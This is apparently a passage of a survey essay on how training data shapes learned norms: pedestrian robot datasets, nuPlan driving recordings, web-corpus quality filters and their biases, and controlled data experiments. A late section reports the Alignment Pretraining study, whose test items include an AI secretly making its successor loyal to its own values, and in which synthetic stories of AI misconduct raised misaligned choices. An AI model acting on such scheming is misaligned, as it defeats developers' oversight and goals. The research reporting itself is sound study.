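To find out which side people pass on, Marpally and colleagues took every pair of moving pedestrians who came within four metres of each other and noted the direction from each to the other at their closest point. If other people are usually on a walker's left at that point, the walker is keeping right.

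People in Bonn and at the three American sites clearly kept right. In Singapore and at the Japanese museum, people tended to keep left in open areas and wide corridors, but less strongly, and the tendency was weaker still in narrow corridors. In each case, people preferred the side on which they drive. At the three crowded Asian sites, many more of the closest approaches were directly in front or behind, because people followed one another in lanes. The method counts followers and overtakers along with people meeting head-on, so the weaker preference may partly reflect fewer head-on encounters rather than less agreement about the side.

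A weak preference changes what a robot can usefully learn. Suppose that 60 percent of people in a narrow corridor keep left. A robot that copies this frequency without looking at the other person ends up on a compatible side with probability

$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

which is barely better than tossing a coin. If 95 percent kept left, the figure would be about 0.91. But the corridor with the weak preference also supplies 40 conflict cases per 100 encounters instead of 5. So recordings from crowded corridors in Singapore may be poor material for learning a side and good material for learning to respond to people.

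When measuring walking speed, Marpally and colleagues left out anyone who averaged less than half a metre per second, to exclude people standing still. At any one site, people walked at much the same speed in open areas and in corridors, but people in Bonn and Singapore walked faster than people at the two Japanese sites. Marpally and colleagues conclude that culture and the general character of a location matter more than layout. Their data can't separate culture from location, though. All the Bonn recordings and many of the Singapore ones were made outdoors, and museum visitors slow down to look at the exhibits. Crowding probably slowed people in Japan, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the Singapore site was crowded too.

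Personal space here means the average distance between two people at their closest, calculated separately for each direction. In open areas, the distance in front of people was similar everywhere, though slightly shorter in Germany and slightly longer in the United States. In corridors at the American and Singaporean sites, this distance was closer to 2.5 metres. The sideways distance was shorter in corridors than in open areas. Marpally and colleagues warn against attributing the sideways differences to culture, because two corridors tagged "wide" can differ in width.

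These distances are also not necessarily the ones people prefer. The averages omit pairs who stayed more than four metres apart, and in a packed corridor they reflect the distances people tolerated. Marpally and colleagues cite a large 2017 study in which preferred distances varied with country, age and gender. A robot that imitates recorded paths learns the distances people kept, whether or not they preferred them.

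### Country or crowd

The ACME sites where people keep left are all crowded, while the German and American sites are less crowded. Comparing countries therefore can't show whether the weaker side preference in Japan and Singapore comes from custom or crowding.

In Singapore and at the museum, the preference was weaker in narrow corridors than in wide ones. Local customs were presumably the same in both, which suggests that space matters. But people in Carnegie Mellon's narrow corridors still clearly kept right, so narrowness alone is not enough to weaken the preference. The most natural explanation is that people give up their usual side when a corridor is both narrow and full. Recordings from a quiet narrow corridor in Japan or a packed one in Germany would test this, but ACME has neither.

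Relying on campuses helps with such comparisons, because students in Bonn and Michigan probably lead more similar lives than shoppers in Bonn and farmers in Michigan. But the results may not hold at a railway station or a street market. Japan is an exception, because 85 percent of the robot hours recorded there come from the museum. A robot trained on ACME's Japanese recordings would mostly learn how to behave around museum visitors. ACME has no overhead video from Spain, so the statement that people there keep right comes from general knowledge, not ACME's measurements.

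### Norms that come from the collection rules

Passers-by react to the person or robot making the recording. In Austin, the operator always walked behind the robot, about two metres away on average. Nguyen and colleagues object that nobody knows how the operator's presence changes people's reactions, but their own walkers wore a large helmet with a laser scanner on top and carried a laptop. A robot trained on either dataset learns how people make way for that recording setup, which may differ from how they treat a robot travelling alone. ACME's remote operators tried to make their robot appear to be alone.

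Instructions can produce several norms at one location. In many places, Nguyen and colleagues had the helmet wearers make three recordings, one casual, one neutral and one in a rush, because the researchers expected speed and distance from others to vary. Each recording is labeled, so a builder can train an agent on only one manner. If the builder ignores the labels, the agent learns a blend of all three, including the behavior of people who were told to hurry.

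Speech is the clearest case. Marpally and colleagues allowed only three stock phrases: "Excuse Me", "Attention, Robot Here" and "Please Give Way". Each is a request to other people, and none is an offer to let them go first. A robot that learns to speak from these recordings can ask for priority in words but can yield it only by how it moves.

The remote operators in Singapore and Spain said afterwards that they used "Excuse Me" and "Please Give Way" when people blocked the robot or it passed close to them. They used "Attention, Robot Here" at doorways and blind corners and for people looking at their phones. The Singapore robot was at most 40 centimetres tall, while the Spanish one was 1.33 metres. The Singapore operators used the "Attention" warning in a wider range of situations, probably because people didn't notice their robot as easily.

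The operators who walked with their robots in Japan said "Excuse Me" themselves, and did so far less often than the remote operators used the speaker, although the two groups recorded similar amounts (8.9 hours against 9.8). They said it when they thought they had disturbed someone, for instance by making people change course at a distance or by cutting between people who were talking. Often nobody was close to the robot. The phrase was therefore mostly a request in Singapore and Spain and something closer to an apology in Japan. A network trained on all four sites would have to learn both uses.

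The teams also looked for the most crowded places and times, which made good use of the operators' time because recordings of an empty corridor don't show how to behave around people. But recordings of empty spaces were also removed, so the dataset overstates how much of a robot's day is spent negotiating with pedestrians and has no demonstrations of how fast to go when nobody is there. Discarding conversations with passers-by also left no examples of how to respond to a curious child.

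Privacy rules varied by institution. Carnegie Mellon and George Mason published people's images unaltered, the teams in Singapore, in Michigan and at Keio blurred faces, and the other three masked whole bodies. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people use gaze and posture to signal where they are going. Marpally and colleagues supply the positions of masked people's joints to make up for some of the lost information, but a robot can't learn to follow a person's gaze from masked images. The masks could also help a network tell the sites apart and learn separately which side to keep to at each one.

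### Four cities in nuPlan

Drivers have a written code, but local practice departs from it. Motional, a company developing robotaxis, recorded the nuPlan dataset in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021), which announced the dataset, mentions Boston's drivers "who love to double park", busy casino pick-up points in Las Vegas, traffic on the left in Singapore, and a "custom precedence pattern for left turns" in Pittsburgh. In the Pittsburgh left, as the habit is known, the first driver waiting to turn goes as soon as the light changes, and oncoming drivers let them, although the law gives the oncoming drivers priority.

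In Boston, other road users do the double-parking, so the recordings mainly demonstrate how Motional's drivers get around double-parked cars. In Pittsburgh, Motional's driver may be the one turning or the one deciding whether to wait, so the recordings can include demonstrations of the local turning custom.

The finished dataset has 1,282 hours of driving. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company told its drivers to "use a natural driving style and drive safely". These instructions can conflict at a Pittsburgh junction, where it is natural to let the other car turn first. A cautious driver from elsewhere might follow the written rule and go first, which could surprise the person waiting to turn. Each driver had to decide in the moment, and a planner cloned from the recordings learns from a mixture of their choices.

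Karnchanachari and colleagues recorded only manual driving. Most comparable datasets mix manual and automated driving, and the researchers feared that a planner trained on such a mixture might imitate "less desirable driving behavior". This precaution is sensible, because a new system could otherwise learn an older system's hesitations, but it also makes the company's own drivers the standard. These drivers travelled between set starting points and goals along routes they already knew, such as the typical robotaxi trips between hotels and casinos on the Las Vegas Strip. A driver who knows the way has less reason to slow down to read a sign or to change lanes late.

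nuPlan excludes night driving and heavy rain because these conditions would have impaired the software that detects other vehicles. This technical decision also affects the norms an agent can learn from the data. People may leave longer gaps on a wet road or approach a crossing more carefully in the dark, and nuPlan has no demonstrations of either.

The team's method of labelling traffic lights could hide some violations. Their software inferred each light's colour from the movement of traffic rather than from camera images. It labelled a light green if vehicles were moving through the junction in the direction that the light controls, and red if they were slowing or waiting. This is practical when most drivers obey the lights, but a driver who runs a red light may cause the software to label it green, so that the recording shows lawful driving. Estimates of how often drivers run red lights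 would probably be too low if they relied on these labels.

### The roads that researchers rely on

A large dataset can come from a very small area. According to Caesar and colleagues, Lyft's prediction dataset has 1,118 hours of recordings from a single 6.8-mile route. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that would be about 3,300 trips along the same streets. A model trained on it could learn precisely how people drive there without being able to tell which habits are peculiar to the route.

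In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) surveyed the datasets used to model how people drive. They found that the dominant datasets come mainly from Singapore and a handful of American and European cities. The thirteen major datasets they list with a stated location cover five countries: the United States, Germany, Greece, China and Singapore. Eight of the thirteen include American roads. Rahmani and colleagues warn that models trained on American highways may behave implausibly in the dense, mixed traffic of South and Southeast Asia.

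Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*, found 647 papers since 2012 that introduced real-world driving datasets, from nearly 50 countries. But a few datasets receive the overwhelming majority of citations. The three most widely used, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, cover only a few cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Yoo and colleagues blame practical obstacles: the smaller datasets are hard to find, their file formats differ, and their download links break when students graduate or grants end. Researchers also benefit from testing on a dataset that other researchers already know.

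Datasets appear to be spread more evenly across regions than citations are. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 191 driving datasets, of which 48 came from Europe (half of them from Germany) and 40 from the United States. More than half came from elsewhere or had no clear origin. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a narrower survey of datasets about street scenes and road safety, counted 19 datasets with recordings from China, 18 from the United States and 14 from Germany, but none from Africa, South America or Central Asia. Another 29 did not report a country, and 25 of those used material from the web.

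However, citations exaggerate the influence of some places on driving norms. KITTI, recorded in and around Karlsruhe, became the standard test for tasks such as detecting objects and estimating a car's own motion. Learning to spot cyclists in Karlsruhe does not teach a network to give way as drivers there do. The five countries in Rahmani and colleagues' list matter more for norms because researchers use the listed datasets to model what drivers do.

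Companies have begun to record in more places. Yoo and colleagues describe an NVIDIA dataset recorded in thousands of cities in the United States and Europe, 25 countries in all. They add that a company's dataset still reflects where the company operates and which regions matter to it commercially.

### People the recordings leave out

Footage from many places doesn't necessarily show a wide variety of people. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, note that widely used driving datasets such as KITTI and Cityscapes put pedestrians into one broad category, whether or not they use a wheelchair, a walker or a cane. People who use these aids may well appear in the footage, but without labels a builder can't easily count them, check how the recorded drivers behaved around them, or give those encounters more weight.

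Liu and colleagues made a dataset of more than 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrian, including a person pushing an empty wheelchair and a person resting on a walker. They filmed it on a single day in a Montréal parking lot, where graduate students acted the parts and swapped equipment during each session. None of the people filmed normally used mobility aids. The images can help a detector recognise a wheelchair, but they are weak evidence of how people who use wheelchairs or walkers move, because someone who has only borrowed the equipment is unlikely to handle a kerb as a daily user does.

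According to *Text to Blind Motion* (2024), no earlier dataset of three-dimensional human motion included people with disabilities. Its dataset records blind pedestrians navigating real urban settings, because they move in markedly different ways depending on their experience and on whether they use a cane, a guide dog or an app.

Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes a friend, Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He moves faster than most pedestrians, looks over his shoulder and doesn't travel in a straight line. Treviranus worries that developers who clean their data to find dominant patterns will discard people like him as noise. ACME's speed analysis shows how this can happen unintentionally. It leaves out anyone slower than 0.5 metres per second, which excludes someone moving steadily with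 a walker at 0.4 along with the people standing still. That person's track remains in the dataset, but the reported walking speeds don't include it.

Recording more encounters with Adam would not be enough, because people misread him too. When he approaches an intersection, well-meaning pedestrians sometimes grab his wheelchair, turn it around and push him back onto the sidewalk. An agent that imitated them would learn to treat him as if he were lost. When most people misunderstand someone, a builder needs demonstrators who know how to behave around that person, or instructions from that person.

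### From recordings to agents

ACME's figures on passing side describe pedestrians filmed from above, but a robot trained by behavioral cloning copies its operator. The operators in Singapore may have kept left as the people around them did, or they may have steered wherever there was room. Even if they always kept left, a network trained on their driving might not learn to do so. Marpally and colleagues tested navigation models on their recordings, but those models had learned from other data.

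Nguyen and colleagues trained an agent on their recordings. They cloned a policy from ten of their roughly 300 walks and ran it on a wheeled vehicle and a four-legged robot, both of which avoided collisions. The demonstration showed that a skill could transfer from people wearing helmets to both machines, but it did not test whether the machines also learned the walkers' habits about which side to keep to and how much distance to leave.

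## Whose writing enters language model training data

People building a language model start with text that others have already published and mostly decide what to discard, whereas people building a robot dataset have to send operators somewhere to collect it. Much of the published text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and kept 3.8 trillion, discarding more than 98 percent.

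### From a crawl to a corpus

Curators extract the text from each page, then usually identify its language, apply simple rules, remove offensive material, delete duplicates, filter for quality and mix in other sources. The order varies, and each step involves a judgement about what a model should imitate.

Curators use a language identifier to estimate the probability that a page is in English, and exclude pages that score below a minimum. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists minimums of 0.50 for Meta's LLaMA, 0.65 for the RefinedWeb corpus and 0.99 for C4, which Google researchers made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. A high minimum favours pages in one easily recognised language, so a page that switches between English and Spanish may be excluded.

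Simple rules then remove menus, spam and fragments. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that C4's rules dropped every line that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark, and every page with fewer than five sentences. Rules like these select continuous prose for models to imitate, and they also remove poems whose lines don't end in punctuation.

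To filter out offensive material, C4's makers dropped any page that contained even one word from a blocklist, such as "porn" or "sex". The list was originally compiled to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A blocklist filter removes pages regardless of who is using a word or why. Many newer pipelines instead use a toxicity classifier, which scores the whole text.

Deduplication deletes repeated text so that a model memorises less and trains on more varied text. Each text then counts once, however many sites have copied it. K2-V2's builders instead treated wide copying as a reason to give a document extra weight.

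Curators often mix the surviving web pages with hand-picked sources. According to Dodge and colleagues, the training data of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was 60 percent filtered Common Crawl, 22 percent web pages collected through Reddit, 16 percent books and 3 percent Wikipedia. For GPT-2, the preceding model, a page qualified if a Reddit post linking to it had at least three upvotes, so users who were only voting on what to read also helped choose the model's training data. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) point out in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 71 percent of Reddit's users in 2016 were male and 59 percent were under 30.

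### Scoring pages by resemblance

The quality filter involves the most explicit judgement about good writing. In the classic version, the curator picks a reference corpus, takes equal numbers of pages from it and from the ordinary crawl, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier scores every page in the crawl between 0 and 1, and the curator keeps the pages above a cutoff. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, note that an ideal classifier would give a page *x* the score

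$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities describe how common such a page is in the reference corpus and in the crawl.

Suppose a crawl contains three pages about canals: an encyclopedia-style history, a forum answer explaining how a lock works, and a diary entry by someone who lives on a boat. The table gives invented counts of such pages per 10,000, followed by the resulting scores.

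| Corpus | History | Forum answer | Diary entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crawl | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Encyclopedia as reference | 180 (score 0.90) | 20 (0.50) | 15 (0.20) |
| Explanatory forum as reference | 5 (0.20) | 180 (0.90) | 40 (0.40) |
| Personal essays as reference | 5 (0.20) | 20 (0.50) | 540 (0.90) |

With a cutoff of 0.8, one page survives each time, and it is always a different one, even though the pages don't change. Their accuracy doesn't affect the score.

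The score also depends on how rare that kind of page is in the crawl. A kind of page that makes up 5 percent of both the reference corpus and the crawl scores 0.5. One that makes up 0.1 percent of the reference corpus and 0.01 percent of the crawl scores 0.91. A strict cutoff therefore selects the kinds of pages that set the reference corpus apart from ordinary writing, even if they are a small part of that corpus. Nait Saada and colleagues saw this effect in trained models. With two of their reference corpora, models trained on strictly filtered pages answered more test questions correctly than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl, but predicted the reference text less well.

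### Whose pages the early filters removed

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. In a random sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31 percent fell into largely sexual clusters, while other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of these pages and judged 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive.

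The blocklist had removed 42 percent of the pages that an existing dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32 percent of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2 percent of those it labelled White-aligned. Other researchers had built the classifier from 60 million tweets and census data.

The blocklist explains only part of the scarcity of African American English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same classifier on 12 open corpora and found the dialect in 0.11 percent of C4's pages without the blocklist and 0.07 percent with it. The classifier is also unreliable on web pages. Three native speakers checked a sample of the pages it had flagged and found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half. Where the classifier was most confident, they found them in only 23 percent. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms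 and musicians' names. Some of the 42 percent that the blocklist removed were probably pages of this kind.

Gururangan and colleagues studied GPT-3's quality filter, which OpenAI had described but not released. They rebuilt it by training a classifier to distinguish a random sample of Common Crawl from Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit. They then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher on average.

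Each effect was modest. The average score rose by one percentage point with each doubling of local home values, and by the same amount with each 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. The combined effect can be larger. Gururangan and colleagues' estimates imply a gap of about 12 points between a public school in an entirely urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, and one of the same size in an entirely rural county where the figures are 20 percent and $100,000. However, all the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools, and subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Part of the gap between rich and poor areas may therefore come from what students write about rather than how they write.

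A high score did not mean that a text was good by other standards. The filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. Its scores for essays from an English proficiency exam depended far more on the question than on the examiner's grade. Pulitzer Prize-winning plays and poetry scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower even than amateur fan fiction.

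In AboutMe, Lucy and colleagues studied a much wider range of authors. They found 10.3 million websites with a page on which the owners describe themselves, picked one other page at random from each site, and ran ten filters on those pages. Four of the filters were classifiers that differed only in their reference corpus, so they are a real version of the canal example. The next table shows which of the owners' self-described roles had the largest share of pages kept if a curator kept only the top 10 percent, and which had the largest share removed if a curator removed only the bottom 10 percent. If a filter treated all roles alike, each share would be about 10 percent.

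| Reference corpus | Pages kept most often | Pages removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | correspondents, 38% | home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | game developers, 43% | home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | correspondents, 32% | quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia | laureates, 35% | wedding planners, 21% |

These filters select pages mainly by subject. Because subject is related to occupation, they also favour people in some occupations over others. They did not consistently favour higher status. Pages by people in prestigious occupations scored only slightly higher, and nearly all the filters removed pages by organisations more often than pages by individuals, even on the same subject. A country's wealth made no significant difference.

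A site's location made the most difference in language identification. One widely used identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from a site associated with Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Many of the East Asian sites sold equipment, and product listings scored badly everywhere, but pages from Asia still had the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic. Some identifiers mistook local names for another language, and some pages did contain two languages. The researchers tested each filter separately, but a real pipeline runs them one after another, so the losses may overlap or add up.

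### Filters that look for educational value

Curators have since moved away from using Wikipedia as the model of good writing. To build the widely used corpus FineWeb-Edu, curators had a large language model rate a sample of pages for educational value from 0 to 5, following written criteria. They then trained a small classifier, which needs less compute, to reproduce the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. The criteria are public, but the classifier copies how the language model applied them.

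Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether style alone could raise a page's rating. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia and told it to keep the information the same. The average rating from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6 percent of the pages went from rejection to acceptance. Two similar classifiers showed the same pattern, and ratings rose in all 26 subject areas. The rewriting may have clarified some pages or introduced errors, so the figures are approximate. The researchers traced part of the problem to the original ratings, which came from a language model. Human raters who applied the same criteria to 100 pages gave ratings that averaged 0.77 points lower. But the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a great deal after rewriting, so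 the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Deas and colleagues' classifier found African American English in 0.0009 percent of pages in FineWeb-Edu, compared with 0.03 percent in a sample of FineWeb, the larger corpus that FineWeb-Edu comes from. They also tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages, and 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to the English associated with white Americans. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as a reference.

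Looser filters would not necessarily bring in good examples of the dialect. Most of the filters scored transcripts of natural conversation above tweets and hip hop lyrics, but there are few such transcripts online. The native speakers thought that 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they recognised the dialect were probably not written by a native speaker. Some of these texts came from corporate social media accounts that were imitating the dialect to sell things. A model trained on more of this text would partly learn marketers' imitations of how Black Americans talk.

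The educational standard has also spread to other languages. For *Judging Quality Across Languages*, Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had 15 people rate 511 English pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria. They machine-translated the pages into 35 languages and used the ratings to choose which language models would judge web pages in those languages. Compared with rule-based filtering, the resulting filter improved benchmark results by 4.6 percent and kept 4.8 percent more text. A stricter version improved results by 7.2 percent but kept less text. Speakers of smaller languages may therefore get better models without the filter discarding more of their scarce writing. But the human ratings all come from English pages, and this standard might undervalue what a page about Finnish local history teaches a Finnish reader.

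Machine-generated text can also serve as the standard for quality filters. *MiniCPM4* (2025) assumes that text which improves a model should also make good positive examples for a quality classifier, and its positive examples include textbook-style passages generated by a language model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that other teams have had language models rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia and then trained on the results. The rewritten pages keep the author's content but take their style from the rewriting model, so an author whose page passes every filter may still have no influence on how the new model writes.

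### Political content in open corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled at least 170,000 English documents from each of four pretraining corpora: RefinedWeb, an older corpus called the Pile, and the two corpora behind Olmo 3. They used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 5 percent of the documents leaned left or right. Each corpus had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

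The true imbalance may be larger, because on a test set of human-labelled news articles, the labelling models found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. The left-leaning documents were more often about minority rights and affordable housing, and the right-leaning documents about taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

Ceron and colleagues also examined the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The balance of opinion on each issue leaned the same way in all four corpora, although its strength varied on foreign and economic policy. They infer that curation has little effect on a corpus's overall political direction. If so, the lean comes mostly from what people publish online and what the crawl collects. The evidence is indirect, because they compared finished corpora rather than the same crawl before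 and after filtering.

Olmo 3's post-training examples contained less political material, but the imbalance was greater, at 6.28 to 1 in one set and 4.46 to 1 in another. The positions in the training data correlated strongly with the models' own answers, but this is not enough to show that the data caused them. Ceron and colleagues want developers to document the composition of their data so that others can trace a model's behaviour to it. They do not recommend equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents.

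### Choosing filters by benchmark

Curators can reply that they choose filters by measured performance rather than taste. Li and colleagues kept the model and training procedure fixed, changed only the training text, and compared scores on standard tests. On a set of 22 tasks, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model scored 35.7 when the filter used Wikipedia as its reference corpus and 37.5 when it used an approximation of GPT-3's mixture. It scored 41.0 with the best reference corpus, which combined instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. People's judgements of page quality, by contrast, were of little use in finding good training text.

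This argument is strong because the test is public and repeatable, and because its results counted against the deference to Wikipedia that earlier critics had complained about. The test also saves money, since a model trained on Li and colleagues' corpus performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B across 53 tasks with less than a sixth of the computation. Later curators work the same way. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) ranks filters by training a small model on the text each one selects and averaging its rank across benchmarks.

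However, people also choose the benchmarks used to judge filters. Nait Saada and colleagues used the questions from one benchmark, a set of school science questions, as the reference corpus, and got better results on that benchmark than with any other reference corpus they tried. Choosing a filter by its benchmark results has a similar but less direct effect, because it favors filters that select text useful for the test. Deas and colleagues observe that popular benchmarks draw on academic exams and descriptions of videos, which are unlikely to contain African American English. A filter can therefore remove nearly all African American English without lowering the benchmark score.

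Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether the classifier's score measures quality in general. Clean text is easier to learn from, so training on it can produce a better model even for messy text. They saw this effect when they compared training on clean documents with training on deliberately damaged ones, but not when they compared high-scoring text with low-scoring text. They concluded that the score has more to do with similarity in style or subject.

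Benchmarks can also fail to show which cutoff is better. Li and colleagues' best filter kept the top 10 percent of pages. Keeping the top 15 percent lowered the average score on the 22 tasks from 41.0 to 39.8, but on all 53 tasks the two cutoffs scored nearly the same, at 21.4 and 21.5. The looser cutoff admits 50 percent more pages, and whether the people who wrote those extra pages are worth including depends on which average the curator uses.

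Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is unavoidable and argue that no corpus suits every purpose. Benchmark results can justify a filter for the purposes the benchmarks cover. Curators could extend the benchmarks to other purposes, and Deas and colleagues recommend benchmarks that reflect variation in how people use language. Someone would still have to decide what counts as success. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that did not write in African American English, though many of those users would presumably want chatbots to understand them when they write in it. Pretraining does not separate understanding a dialect from writing it, because a model learns to read a dialect by learning to produce it.

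## Experiments that change a language model's training text

To find out what a filter or a choice of sources does to a model, researchers train the same model on two versions of a corpus. If *A(D)* is the model that a procedure *A* produces from a corpus *D*, and *m* is some measure of its behaviour, the effect of switching to a corpus *D′* is

$$\Delta = m\big(A(D')\big) - m\big(A(D)\big)$$

These experiments are the strongest evidence that a choice of text causes a norm, because the text is the only thing the experimenters deliberately change between the two models. But training usually starts from random values, so two runs on identical text differ a little, and a small Δ may be due to chance. A team that removes text also has to train on less text or add other text in its place, and either could also affect the result.

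### Early work on partisan and dated text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two pretrained language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. They then scored the models' reactions to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which places people between −10 and 10 on a social and an economic scale. Training on partisan text generally moved the models toward that text's side. Left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, and training for longer on more partisan text did not push the models to the extremes.

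The same researchers then trained four of the partisan RoBERTa models to detect hate speech, using identical examples for each. Overall accuracy barely differed. But the model built on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people and 86.2 on hate speech against white people, while the one built on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0 and 86.9. These gaps are only a point or two, but they remained after identical training.

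For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They trained four of these on versions of the C4 corpus that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining text and the test material, and further training on examples from the same year as the test material did not eliminate this loss. The effect nearly disappeared in models with 20 million parameters.

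When Longpre and colleagues removed toxic documents from the training text, the models wrote less toxic text but became worse at recognising toxicity. A quality filter improved most test scores but made the models' writing more toxic. Books may be part of the reason, since they rate highly for quality and contain a lot of profanity and sex. They can't be the whole reason, because removing the highest-rated documents also made the writing more toxic.

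### Text about how AI systems behave

The web is full of stories, essays and research papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A language model trained on them and then told that it is an AI assistant might predict that it should act the same way. This idea is known as self-fulfilling misalignment, where a misaligned system is one that acts on aims its developers and users don't share. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Alignment Pretraining*.

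The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of filtered web text from DataComp-LM, followed by 50 billion tokens that included longer and better documents. They trained one model on this text unaltered. For another, they removed nearly all discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the text, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. They trained further models on the unaltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The AI systems misbehave in the documents given to some of these models and behave well in those given to others. The researchers used other language models to write the synthetic documents in the style of news articles, research papers, lectures and film plots.

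The test consists of 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, the model must design its successor, and it can either build in the goals that its developers specified or secretly make the successor loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents about them. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

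| Text about AI in the corpus | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Misconduct added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| Misconduct added only at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Good conduct added only at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 |

"At the end" means that synthetic text made up half of the final billion training tokens. Those 500 million synthetic tokens were about a tenth of the synthetic text that the other models read, but they had a larger effect. So the order in which a model reads its demonstrations matters, as well as their number.

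Random guessing would select the misaligned action half the time. The unaltered model's rate of 44.7 percent is fairly close to that, and adding examples of misconduct throughout training raised it only to 50.8 percent, with no change on situations outside the documents. The evidence that examples of bad conduct teach bad conduct therefore comes mainly from the model trained on them at the end. The evidence that examples of good conduct teach good conduct is stronger, because both models trained on them ended far from chance, including on the textbook questions.

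The effect of removing the discussion of AI is harder to determine, because the filter removed far more than stories about dangerous machines. It was deliberately broad, and technical terms such as "machine learning" triggered it most often. It also removed a passage from a podcast transcript in which the host mostly advertises a free course on networking.

How closely the synthetic documents resembled the test probably mattered a lot. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it had far less effect than the synthetic documents. They suggest that many of the tokens in fiction go to plot and scenery, or that a model of this size can't generalize from a friendly companion in a story to a decision about its own successor. The synthetic documents about high-stakes decisions hardly changed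 the models' answers on general personality traits such as agreeableness. The models seem to have learned a fairly narrow expectation about AI systems in dramatic situations.

### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

Adding bad examples can have the opposite effect once developers start correcting the model. Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice, from different random starting values.

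They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and used an automated service to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. The table gives the Toxigen score, then the Real Toxicity Prompts score, for the model trained on C4 alone and the one trained with 10 percent 4chan text.

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
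| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Training on good responses | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| Training on preferred responses | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |

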